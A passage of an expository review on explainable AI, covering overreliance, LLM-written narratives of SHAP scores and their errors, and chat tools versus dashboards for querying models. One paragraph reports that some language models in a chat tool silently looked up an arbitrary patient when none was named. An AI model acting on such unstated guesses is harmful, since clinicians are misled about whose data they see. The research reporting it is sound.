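Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an output against what they stand to gain. This may help explain why the same people catch some errors and miss others. On this account, overreliance is often a choice to save effort, and an explanation reduces it only by making the output easy enough to check that doing so is worthwhile.

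A simple version of the rule is that a check pays when

$$c<p\times d\times L$$

where *c* is the cost of checking, *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal an error, and *L* is the loss if the error gets through. Suppose one output in ten is wrong, an error costs an engineer 60 minutes of extra work, and a check always finds it. The expected loss is 0.10 × 60 = 6 minutes, so she should spend at most 6 minutes checking. If the check finds only half of the errors, the limit is 3 minutes.

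Suppose again that a check always finds the error. If an explanation cuts the check from 10 minutes to 4, she will catch errors she would have missed. If it cuts the check from 30 minutes to 10, the check still takes too long to be worth doing. If it cuts the check from 5 minutes to 2, she saves time but catches no more errors, because she would have checked anyway. The longest check worth doing also gets shorter as models improve. At an error rate of 2% it is only 72 seconds, so people who use a very good model may sensibly stop checking it, and its remaining errors will reach the people they affect.

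Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 online participants, who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The explanation was the AI's route drawn on the maze, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. In small and medium mazes, people who saw the route followed wrong suggestions as often as people who did not. In large mazes, which take a lot of effort to solve alone, seeing the route reduced this overreliance. The researchers had expected a benefit in medium mazes too. Explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more, and so did higher pay for correct answers.

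The maze is a favourable case for explanations because anyone can see a line crossing a wall, whereas a SHAP chart has no such visible sign of an error.

### How well the account fits the evidence

Reliability signals fit this account well. They don't change how long a check takes, but they help people decide where to spend their effort. If the model is wrong on 30% of similar cases, the engineer can justify 18 minutes of checking instead of 6. If the signal overstates the model's reliability, she will skip the check, as many of the people guessing incomes seem to have done.

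The results from hospitals mostly fit as well. A mark on a head scan shows a doctor exactly where to look, so she can check the finding quickly. If the AI misses a bleed, there is presumably no mark, and she has to search the whole scan as before. A heat map on a chest image shows which areas influenced the model, but a clinician still has to judge whether the patient has pneumonia. The sonographers needed the same skill to judge whether two images matched as to date the pregnancy by eye, so the explanation saved them little work. Several of the radiologists staging cancer said the more detailed explanations were not worth the effort of interpreting them.

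Written explanations may have done badly on the visual puzzles because students had to translate them back into shapes, and well on the LSAT because the explanations and questions were both arguments in words. But Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and written arguments, and found that the arguments helped no more than showing the model's confidence. Their arguments were at most two sentences long and their participants were online workers, which might explain the difference, though nobody has tested this.

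The account fits less well with evidence that explanations can make people worse at catching errors. Under this account, people should ignore an explanation that doesn't make checking easier, and do as well as they would without it. But on two of the three tasks that Bansal and colleagues set, people accepted more wrong answers when they were given explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that people followed an AI more often when it gave neutral reasons in prose, with no gain in accuracy.

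One way to repair the account is to assume that people act on the error rate they believe. If a fluent explanation persuades the engineer that the chance of an error is 2% when it is really 10%, she will spend about a minute checking when six would be justified. This is plausible, but it lets the account fit almost any result after the fact. Researchers could test it by asking people to estimate the chance of an error before and after they read the explanation, then timing how long they spend checking.

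The loss in the formula is the decision-maker's own, which may be much smaller than the loss to everyone else. A loan officer who wrongly refuses an applicant will probably never hear about it, so even a check that takes very little effort may not seem worthwhile to her. Checking may not have seemed worthwhile to most participants in these experiments either, since they risked a few dollars at most. Doctors with real patients have more reason to check but less time to do it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that few studies follow how people's reliance changes as they get used to a system.

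## Turning technical explanations into plain language automatically

The lender's four intermediaries can explain 96 of the 2,000 predictions its model makes each day. A language model could write about all 2,000, so it is an obvious candidate to replace the person who puts a SHAP chart into words. This prose version of a technical explanation is called a narrative explanation. The language model works from attribution scores that another program has already computed, and plays no part in the prediction.

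### From a prediction to a paragraph

The process starts with the predictive model's output, such as the 0.80 risk of brake-pad failure on one turbine. Software calculates the SHAP values, sorts them by size regardless of sign, and keeps only the top few. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) kept three, and *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) kept four. A short list keeps the text readable, but its values no longer add up to the prediction. For a turbine model with 1,400 inputs, the omitted values could account for most of the prediction.

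The software then assembles a prompt, the written instructions for the language model. Van den Bulck and colleagues include the background of the data, an explanation of SHAP values, and the person's details next to the averages for people who were accepted. Their prompt also gives the predicted probability, the threshold for refusal and the top three features with their scores, and ends with rules on content and style. The averages are important because a value such as a brake temperature of 95 °C is hard to interpret without a normal value to compare it with.

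For the turbine, the prompt might contain the table below. The SHAP values come from the earlier worked example, and the readings are invented.

| Feature | Reading | Fleet average | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake temperature | 95 °C | 60 °C | +0.40 |
| Vibration | 2.0 mm/s | 2.5 mm/s | +0.20 |

The vibration is below average but still raises the predicted risk. This looks odd, though it could happen if failing pads had tended to damp vibration in past records. A sound narrative reports it anyway:

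> The model estimates a 0.80 risk of brake-pad failure, compared with an average of 0.20. Brake temperature contributed most, adding 0.40. It is 95 °C, well above the fleet average of 60 °C. Vibration added 0.20, although at 2.0 mm/s it is below average. These figures describe the model's estimate and do not show what is wrong with the brake.

A faulty narrative can read better:

> The brake pad is dragging, which has heated the brake to 95 °C and pushed the risk of failure up to 0.80. Fortunately, vibration is low at 2.0 mm/s, which reduces the risk.

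This version includes a made-up cause for the heat and reverses the direction of the vibration's effect. Engineers might well find it more convincing, because it matches what they know about brakes.

### Checking the narrative against the scores

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, developed an automatic check that later systems have adopted. A second language model reads the narrative and lists each feature's rank, the direction of its effect and its value. Ordinary code then compares the list with the SHAP table. For rank, direction and value separately, the score is

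$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{statements that match the table}}{\text{statements found in the narrative}}$$

The faulty turbine narrative scores 100% for rank and value, because temperature comes first and both readings are right. It scores 50% for direction, and the check flags the vibration. The check does not flag the dragging pad, because the table has no row for the pad's condition.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also extracted such added assumptions and tried to score their plausibility by how predictable the wording was to a language model. When He and Martens tried the same measure, they found it uninformative and dropped it. It would probably not have helped here, because a dragging pad is a plausible reason for a hot brake.

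This gap will be hard to close because researchers want narratives to include causes. Van den Bulck and colleagues say a narrative links causes to effects, while a description merely restates the scores. But attribution scores do not by themselves show cause, so the more a narrative reads like a story, the more of it has to come from the language model's general knowledge.

The check also misses vague writing. He and Martens count a value that the narrative omits as correct, and Van den Bulck and colleagues leave it out of the calculation. Under either rule, describing the brake only as "very hot", without giving the temperature, does not lower a narrative's score.

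### Systems that write and check narratives

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) introduced XAIstories, which used GPT-4 to write narratives from SHAP values and counterfactuals. The researchers relied heavily on surveys to evaluate them. Over 90% of respondents who were not data scientists found the SHAP narratives convincing, as did over 75% of data scientists. This shows that the narratives were plausible, but so is the faulty turbine narrative. Some of the data scientists pointed out that the narratives involved assumptions. The researchers left assessing those assumptions, and testing the narratives with domain experts, to later work.

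Zytek, who was first author on the wind-turbine study, also built *Explingo* (2024) with colleagues. Its Narrator writes a narrative from each feature's name, value and SHAP contribution, following a few samples that show the style an application needs. For the samples, a turbine company could use summaries its monitoring team has already written. The Grader then uses a language model to score the narrative on its quality and on whether it conveys the right information.

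He and Martens went further and used the check to revise the text. An evaluator extracts the claims, compares them with the SHAP table and reports any errors to the narrator, which rewrites the text. In some versions, a critic also supplies the correction. The researchers started with the worst of four batches, in which the evaluator found errors in 30 of 100 narratives. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no critic, the system cut this to 6 and then to 3.

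The same evaluator guided the revisions and counted the errors that remained. The researchers reviewed the narratives it still flagged and found that some were arguably sound. They did not check for errors it had missed, because an earlier validation had found none. Even if the count is right, a 3% error rate would give the lender 60 faulty narratives a day, the same as the number of wrong predictions its model makes.

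He and Martens also tried adding an agent to make the prose more coherent, but this undid most of the gain. Depending on the version, 25 or 28 narratives still had errors at the end. The agent sometimes suggested grouping similar features, which changed their order of importance, or reversing an effect to fit common sense. A human editor who doesn't know the model could introduce the same errors.

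*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains predictions of death among heart-failure patients in intensive care. Code writes the sections that list the main factors behind each prediction and the patient's readings, so the language model has fewer chances to get them wrong. The language model writes a final interpretation that combines these sections with the patient's notes, medical terminology, and clinical thresholds from published research.

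The features named in these narratives accounted for 94.2% of the SHAP total the researchers wanted covered. That total excluded the abstract numbers the model uses to summarise a patient's diagnoses, because nobody can put them into words. On a stricter test, 71.8% of the required items had the right name, value and direction. Some of this shortfall may have occurred because the researchers recalculated the SHAP values for each run.

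A language model judge gave the narratives 0.807 for overall quality, against 0.558 for SHAP results written out as text. Its faithfulness scores were almost the same (0.761 and 0.753), so nearly all the improvement was in plausibility, usefulness and making sense of the case. The scores come from 30 runs with the patient's data held fixed, and no clinician took part. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the system still invented information. With a small language model, some narratives said a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when the data showed otherwise.

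A doctor who reads only the final interpretation also cannot tell which statements explain the model's prediction and which come from the notes or the literature. In one example, the interpretation says that the patient's low oxygen level is probably due to fluid in the lungs. This may be medically sound, but it isn't part of the model's calculation, and the prompt forbids any mention of SHAP.

### Why a perfect score does not make a narrative faithful to the model

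All these checks measure faithfulness to the attribution scores. He and Martens assume the scores are faithful to the predictive model. If they aren't, a narrative can report them accurately and still misdescribe how the model reached its output.

SHAP values depend on how the software treats unknown sensor readings, so one calculation for the turbine might rank temperature first and another might rank vibration first. A language model could write a narrative from each, and both would score 100% on the check, even though the engineer would get conflicting accounts of what mattered most.

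Testing whether a narrative is faithful to the model means changing the inputs and rerunning the model. Software could do this for every narrative, but none of the checks described here does.

### Errors in the direction of an effect

Even the narrower kind of faithfulness depends heavily on the choice of language model. Van den Bulck and colleagues used data on German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese students and American law school applicants. From each dataset they selected 100 people who had received an unfavourable decision from a model, and had five language models explain each decision. The table gives the average accuracy across the four datasets.

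| Language model | Values right | Directions right | Order right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

If the lender's 2,000 daily narratives each covered three features, they would contain about 1,430 reversed directions at Ministral's error rate and 84 at Claude's. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes. But lenders that keep personal data on their own computers may prefer a small model, which would give applicants less faithful explanations.

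In 86% of the cases where a narrative reversed a feature's direction, it presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". The two small models made this error on 51 to 59% of helpful features, and Claude on 3%. An average of 71 or 76% therefore makes the small models look better than they are, because they do worst when the predictive model has done something unexpected. A loan officer most needs an explanation in those cases, since she could have guessed the others.

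In a third of the student cases, all three top features pointed towards passing, so none supported the decision to place the student in a remedial class. The researchers had set the threshold for remedial classes at a predicted failure risk of only 10%, so even a student with a good record could be placed in one. Ministral and Mistral Large generated narratives that presented strengths as weaknesses, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". An accurate narrative would have explained that the threshold was low.

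A refused applicant who believes such a statement may spend months trying to change something that was already in her favour. The statement would also be hard to reconcile with the EU Court of Justice's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" to a person's data.

### How the errors fall on different groups

The falsehoods can affect some groups more than others even when the language model does not use group membership. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini's narratives reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, apparently based on an assumption that employers value longer experience. More women than men had one to five years of experience (53% against 26%), so the narratives gave the right direction for the most important feature's effect for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

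The same feature caused a gap between younger and older employees. When the researchers relabelled young employees as older and changed nothing else, accuracy only fell from 34% to 32%. The employees' work histories had triggered the errors, so hiding their ages from the language model would not have prevented them.

The two most faithful models showed no significant group differences in accuracy, but they treated groups differently in other ways. Claude told 38% of non-white law school applicants, and 12% of white ones, that race and gender had played no part in the decision. This was true, but the narratives were limited to 250 words, and those for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 28.0% when the researchers withheld race and gender. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to boys than to girls, and changing only a girl's label to "boy" produced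 the difference.

Withholding these details removed most such differences. With the details withheld and one of the two most faithful models in use, there was no significant difference between groups, though samples of 100 could easily miss small ones. The researchers didn't ask applicants to read the narratives, so the effect on their decisions to appeal or reapply is unknown.

### Whether good narratives improve decisions

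A narrative that passes every check still has to help somebody decide. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness* with 2,730 judgments on five tasks, all made by language models standing in for people.

The predictive model forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from its use in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote narratives for 60 test weeks. They had scored 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for narrative quality in an earlier study. They also acted as the judges and were told to answer like someone with a limited background in statistics. In every comparison below, the judges had the input data and SHAP values whether or not they had a narrative.

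| Task | Right without narrative | Right with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, with mismatched narratives as a control | 45.0% | 47.9% (45.8% if mismatched) |
| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal week as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
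| Recognise unusual inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The last two rows are parts of one task. None of the small gains in the table was statistically significant. Without a narrative, the judges had the same information in the first two rows, yet scored 41.7% in one experiment and 45.0% in the other, so a gap of a few points means little. The experiments were too small to rule out a useful benefit, particularly for studying examples.

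As a control, the researchers gave each judge a narrative about the wrong week. The judges did about as well as before, which suggests that they made little use of the text.

On a five-point scale, the judges' confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, regardless of its content. Their figures support this only weakly. The rise with the wrong narrative narrowly missed significance, and in the first experiment, adding a narrative to the SHAP values and accuracy figures did not significantly raise the judges' confidence.

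The result for unusual inputs is much stronger. The researchers replaced the household's past consumption with extreme values, very low in the cold season and very high in the warm season, then regenerated the forecast, SHAP values and narrative. The judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without narratives, but only 15% with them. The narratives described the SHAP values as though the inputs made sense, so checking them against those values would have found no errors. A turbine engineer with a broken temperature sensor would face the same risk of trusting an unreliable prediction.

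The instructions may have contributed by requiring an account of how much the reader could trust the forecast. One of the resulting narratives included the advice that "you can reasonably trust the prediction" within about 25 kWh, but the forecast was off by 33 kWh. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the narrative. In this experiment, one line of code comparing the latest week's consumption with its past range would have caught every altered case.

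It is unclear how these results would carry over to people. Lukassen and colleagues think people might be misled more, because fluent writing tends to impress them. But their judges could read a table of SHAP values, and the narrative mostly repeated it. An engineer who can't read the table has more to gain from a narrative. The researchers didn't test the comparison that would matter most to her, between a narrative and no usable explanation.

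### What human readers report

People like plain-language explanations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 online participants seven charts from explanation methods, on topics such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Participants saw the charts both alone and with text that GPT-5.6 Sol had written from the image and some background. With the text, they rated their understanding of how the model worked at 3.96 on a five-point scale, up from 3.61, and their trust in its prediction at 4.01, up from 3.76. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most.

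These are ratings of how well people felt they understood. Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants could interpret the charts correctly, notice an error or decide when to rely on the model, but they recommend that future studies do. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have read the text instead of puzzling over the chart, or skimmed both.

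The higher trust may not come from understanding the chart either. In their prompt, the researchers asked for any available evidence that the tool improves accuracy, so the text for the circuit boards ended with the statement that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That is a good reason to trust the tool, but it could have been given in a single sentence under the chart. An earlier group of 63 people read explanations from the older GPT-4o, and their ratings rose by at least as much (0.43 for understanding and 0.30 for trust). If better explanations earned higher ratings, the ratings should have risen more with the newer model, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

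Neither Lukassen and colleagues nor Truss and colleagues tested people's decisions. Lukassen's team tested decisions without human participants, and Truss's team surveyed people. The earlier experiments with puzzles and law school questions did test people's decisions, with mixed results, but the explanations in them were arguments for an answer rather than descriptions of attribution scores.

A wind turbine operator could run the missing test on past alerts, including some from turbines with faulty sensors. It would give some engineers the SHAP chart, others a narrative, and others a narrative with a warning about unusual readings. It would then count how many of the faulty-sensor alerts each group would send a crew to investigate.

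## Dashboards and chat tools that let users question a model

An engineer who reads a narrative gets the answer to a question someone else chose. If she wants to know what the model would predict for a cooler brake, or how similar turbines fared in the past, she still has to ask technical staff. Interactive tools let her find out herself, either by using the charts and controls on a dashboard or by asking a chat tool questions in ordinary language.

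### Three views of one prediction

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a free dashboard from Google that needs only a trained model and some sample data. One tab lets users view and edit individual cases. Another compares the model's error rates between groups, such as men and women, and a third summarises the values of each feature.

Their running example is a model that predicts from US census records whether someone earns at least $50,000. One person had made $3,411 from selling assets, and the model gave a score of 0.336, below the 0.5 needed for a "yes". When the researchers changed the $3,411 to $20,000, the score rose to 0.991. They then looked up the most similar person for whom the model had predicted a high income, and that person had made nothing from selling assets. The tool finds this match by adding up the differences between two people over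 all features, after scaling each numeric difference by how much that feature normally varies.

The two results seem to contradict each other, since one suggests that a larger gain helps and the other that a smaller gain does. A partial dependence plot, which shows how the prediction changes as one feature varies, explained both. The model had learned that a small gain goes with a low income, while a large gain or no gain can go with a high income. A user who opened only one of the first two views would have seen only half of this pattern.

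The tool has also exposed faults. A machine learning researcher at a large technology company noticed that the plot for one feature was flat in every case, although the feature should have mattered. The researcher checked the code and found a bug that had kept the feature from reaching the model in live use. A domain user might have spotted the flat line but would have needed someone else to find the bug.

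Wexler's team had hoped to serve journalists, activists and civil society groups. But people need a trained model and a dataset to use the tool, so its audience turned out to be more technical, and the team tested it only with people who had some experience of machine learning.

### Setting up a dashboard once for many users

Technical staff can do this preparation for users. Zytek and colleagues developed the Sibyl software for child welfare screening and then adapted it for wind turbines. Sibyl separates the code that computes explanations from the screens that display them. The developers, who were working on five views, rebuilt the screens in a simpler framework so they could change them quickly after each round of comments from the monitoring team.

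| View | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Explore a Prediction | Which readings raised or lowered this turbine's risk? |
| Similar Turbines | What happened to turbines with similar readings in the past? |
| Compare Timeframes/Turbines | What changed between a normal prediction and an alert? |
| Understand the Model | Which readings matter most across all turbines? |
| Explore a Feature | How does the model use this reading, and what values are usual? |

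Pyreal, the library that computes Sibyl's explanations, also translates them into terms that users know. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts house prices. Developers often rescale data to suit a model, so an ordinary SHAP chart might show a neighbourhood's median income as 1.23. It might also show the location as a latitude and longitude. Pyreal shows $34,231 and the name of the neighbourhood instead. If the developer has split a category into several yes-or-no columns, Pyreal adds up their SHAP values to give one value for the category.

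The developer specifies these conversions once, when setting up the application. After that, an intermediary can produce any of the available explanations with one line of code and does not need to know which algorithm computes it. Sibyl's screens let users open an explanation with just a click.

The researchers asked 94 people to rate the usefulness of charts with and without the conversions on a five-point scale. Among people outside the property business, those with little experience of data rated the converted charts 3.06 and the unconverted ones 2.40. Those with more experience slightly preferred the unconverted charts (3.01 against 2.73). The 30 participants who had worked in real estate rated the two versions similarly on the housing data (2.88 with conversions, 2.72 without).

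The comments are more encouraging than these ratings. One reader of an unconverted chart asked, "what does -0.58 bedrooms mean?" With converted charts, people more often questioned the model itself, for example by objecting that income had too much influence on the price. Converted charts drew only seven such comments and unconverted charts drew one, but oversight depends on people being able to raise these objections. Some misunderstandings remained with the converted charts. Each record described a block of houses, but one real-estate worker could not see why it had 190 bedrooms.

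### Why users still have to know which view to open

A dashboard contains all the answers, but users must find the view that answers their question. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) asked 45 health workers to look up facts about a diabetes model. The workers made 47.4% of their dashboard mistakes on two questions about the most important features for one patient. To answer these questions, they had to find the right tab, switch to the local explanation for that patient and sort the features.

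In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) asked five health workers and students which feature had contributed most to the prediction for one heart patient. All five instead named the feature that mattered most to the model overall. The dashboard showed the chart for that patient (local) next to the chart for the whole model (global), and two of the five said they weren't sure which one to use. A doctor who made this mistake might attribute a patient's result to a feature that had barely affected it.

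### How a chat tool answers a question

Chat tools are meant to take over this matching. Suppose a doctor asks the Explainability Assistant, the chat tool that Barbu and colleagues tested, what the model predicted for patient 42 and which features contributed most. The tool then works in four steps:

1. It sends the question to a language model, with part of the earlier conversation and a list of 20 functions. Each entry states when to use the function and what information it needs.
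2. The language model returns two function calls, one for the prediction and one for patient 42's feature attributions, along with a sentence describing what it is about to do.
3. The tool's own server runs both functions on the real heart-disease model and the patient's data.
4. The tool puts the results into templates that its developers wrote in advance, and displays them next to the sentence and the list of functions.

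The language model only interprets the request, and a separate model makes the prediction. This isn't obvious to users. When asked what kind of model made the predictions, one participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model behind the chat. A decision tree actually made them, so this participant would have been judging the reliability of the wrong system.

TalkToModel, which Slack and colleagues built in 2022, uses an older method. It translates each question into a small programming language with operations such as filtering patients, changing a value or ranking features. For each new dataset, the software generates 20,000 to 40,000 example questions with translations and trains a language model on them. The best version translated 76.8% of test questions exactly right for diabetes data, 66.4% for data on reoffending and 63.5% for credit data. Accuracy fell to between 24% and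 51% on questions that combined operations in ways absent from the training examples.

TalkToModel blocks any translation that breaks the rules of its language, so every translation will run. This prevents crashes, but a mistranslated question can produce a correct answer to a different question.

The Explainability Assistant replaces the special training with a list of function descriptions. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool on 100 requests about a building's energy use, and the best language model chose exactly the right functions for 94. Three other models scored between 74 and 91, depending on the test set. The two tools were tested on different requests and data, and general-purpose language models improved greatly between the two studies, so the rise from 77% to 94% doesn't show how much function calling contributed.

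Barbu and colleagues then ran a harder test with 343 requests about heart patients. The best of six models got 89.8% right. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the model they used with the health workers, got 86.9% right overall but only 2 of the 15 requests that conflicted with something earlier in the conversation. The correct response to those requests was a clarifying question, but the model nearly always ran a function instead. When the user hadn't named a patient, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 sometimes looked up patient 0 or patient 1 without notifying the user. The doctor would then see an accurate explanation of another patient's result. The list of functions on the screen includes the patient's number, so a careful reader could catch the error.

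### Keeping the results away from the language model

In the health version of the Explainability Assistant, the language model never receives the results of the functions it requests. Patient records stay on the hospital's server, which matters if an outside company runs the language model. That company would still receive whatever the doctor types, including any patient names or test results.

This design also prevents the worst fault of automatic narratives, because a language model that never receives the SHAP values cannot reverse the direction of an effect or invent a cause for it. However, it also can't interpret the results or detect that it has requested the wrong ones. One participant complained that the tool tended to return a ranked table when asked for the single most important factor. The energy version can send summaries of results to the language model, which weakens this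 protection.

TalkToModel also fills in templates, but it makes another decision for the user, namely which attribution method to use. It runs SHAP once and LIME with four different settings, then tests how much the prediction moves when it disturbs the features that each explanation ranks highest:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(x)-f(x+\epsilon_n\odot m_k)\bigr|$$

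Here *f(x)* is the original prediction, *m<sub>k</sub>* selects the explanation's top *k* features, and *ε<sub>n</sub>* is a small random change to them. The tool averages over 10,000 such changes, repeats this for every *k* up to half the number of features, and normally shows the explanation with the highest score. If two explanations score almost the same, it shows the more stable one.

This checks whether an explanation is faithful to the model, which the systems for writing narratives did not do. But the chosen explanation may only be the best of a poor set. A loan officer comparing two applicants may also unknowingly see SHAP values for one and LIME values for the other.

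### Finding answers faster

People find facts about a model faster by chat than with a dashboard. The 45 health workers in Slack's study answered five questions with TalkToModel and five with a dashboard. With chat, they gave up less often, made fewer mistakes and got about 79% of all questions right, compared with 49% on the dashboard. Thirteen people with machine learning training got 94% right with chat and 46% with the dashboard. The median time per question across all participants was 76 seconds with chat and 159 with the dashboard. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient, so the study measured how well people could look things up, but not whether they could tell when the model was wrong.

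Krjutškov and colleagues ran a similar comparison with three energy specialists, who all preferred chat. Each specialist answered five questions with each tool. Together they got only one more answer right with chat (15 of 15) than with the dashboard (14 of 15). They also used the dashboard first, so they had already practised before using chat.

Barbu and colleagues recruited ten people to compare a chat tool with a dashboard, but excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI help or other misconduct. The remaining five, who were health workers and students, mostly found chat easier to use and understand, but trusted the two tools about equally. The researchers interviewed three of them, who all wanted chat and dashboard in a single tool. One thought a dashboard looked more professional in a clinic. Another participant pointed out that family doctors in Estonia have no access to one of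 the model's inputs, an X-ray count of major blood vessels, a problem that no interface could fix.

All three studies used the same free dashboard, Explainer Dashboard, which offers many technical charts. They are good evidence that chat is easier than this dashboard, but none compared chat with a dashboard that an intermediary had tailored to its users, like the one the turbine company's monitoring team was helping to tailor.

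### Chat and overreliance

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how people make decisions with these tools. Each of the 306 participants judged ten loan applications alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. The advice was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The other groups could also explore five kinds of explanation through a dashboard, a scripted chat with buttons, a scripted chat that referred to the person's own reasons, or a free chat with a language model.

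| Support | Final answers right | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 57% | 35% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 50% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 23% | 60% | 52 min |
| Scripted chat using own reasons | 64% | 26% | 52% | 45 min |
| Language model chat | 63% | 11% | 48% | 62 min |

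The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, and every group would have done better on average by copying the AI. The third column, which matters most for oversight, shows how often people kept a correct answer when the AI gave wrong advice. People with no explanations did so 57% of the time, while those who chatted with a language model did so 11% of the time, even though they spent almost three times as long on the study. The language model group also did significantly worse on this measure than the dashboard group, but the scripted chat groups did not, so the problem may lie more in fluent prose than in conversation. The language model in this study saw the results and wrote about them, which the health version of the Explainability Assistant prevents. No study has yet tested whether that design reduces overreliance.

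The researchers added the language model group after registering their plan for the study, so that group's results need repeating. They also state in their abstract that chat gave people a better understanding of the AI than the dashboard did, but their test of that hypothesis did not support it. The language model group understood less by one measure, because the features they named as important to their decisions matched the SHAP ranking less well. This measure is questionable, since someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would also score badly.

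A chat tool might help more if people knew that the model was flawed and had time to learn its faults. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model of hourly bike rentals on too little data, so it made odd predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. The 42 participants practised on 16 cases, with charts of how each feature affected the prediction and feedback on the right answer. Half could question a language model about the charts, and the other half could read a page of questions and answers. All 42 then made predictions for new cases without help.

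The participants were more accurate than the model, with an average error of 99 rentals against its 121. The chat group's error was 101 and the readers' was 98, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups were also about equally good at identifying where the model went wrong, getting 34% and 31% of the questions right, where guessing would give 17%.

This is a rare case of people improving on a model, but it doesn't show that explanations caused the improvement. Everybody saw the charts and the feedback, there was no group without assistance, and most people know that few cyclists go out in a gale. Participants also made little use of the assistance. For an organisation with few specialists, the useful result is the one for the written page, because staff can write a page once and it needs no language model.

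### Reading more into an explanation than it shows

People who find the right chart can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The model had given a fictional applicant, Alex, a score of 31. Participants saw a SHAP chart, a counterfactual explanation and curves showing how his score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed. For each explanation, they answered four questions: which features mattered most, whether a given feature had raised or lowered his score, what would happen if that feature increased, and what he could change to reach 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four questions.

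| Explanation | What it shows | What people wrongly inferred |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | Which features mattered most to Alex's score, and whether each raised or lowered it | How the score would change if a feature increased (4 of 9 people) |
| Counterfactual | Changes that would bring the score to 50 | That the features to change had mattered most to the score of 31 (7 of 9) |
| Curves | How the score would change with each feature | That the steepest curve belonged to the most important feature, and that the curves held for other applicants (all 9) |

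Participants correctly read what each chart showed. When a question went beyond the chart, they rarely said they couldn't tell, and instead made up a rule for how the explanation worked. One reasoned that a feature had the "steepest curve so it affected the current result the most".

A simple model shows why this fails. Suppose a score is the sum of each feature multiplied by a fixed weight. If the features are independent, each one's SHAP value is

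$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight, which is also the slope of the curve, *x<sub>i</sub>* is Alex's value and *x̄<sub>i</sub>* is the average. Suppose (with invented numbers) that his payment record has a weight of 2 but is exactly average. Its share is zero, however steep the curve. His account has a weight of only 0.5 per month of age but is 40 months younger than average, so it takes 20 points off his score.

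The formula also shows that a negative share can come from a value that is too high. If each extra loan lowers Alex's score by 3 points and he has two more loans than average, the share is −6, and he needs fewer loans to raise his score. One interviewee had wrongly concluded that features with negative shares "were low and we need to increase them".

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", because readers need to know details that the explanation hides to interpret it correctly. They then tried two remedies. The first was to show all three explanations together, as a dashboard does. Participants tended to settle on a favourite and use it for every question. They took other charts that seemed consistent with it as confirmation of their rule, and some ignored charts that were hard to reconcile.

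The other remedy was a chat tool that answered each question with the right kind of explanation. People got the information they wanted but often kept their mistaken rule. One participant, after reading about feature attributions, still believed the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones. The tool had never told them why the first explanation couldn't answer their question.

### A tool that states what an explanation cannot show

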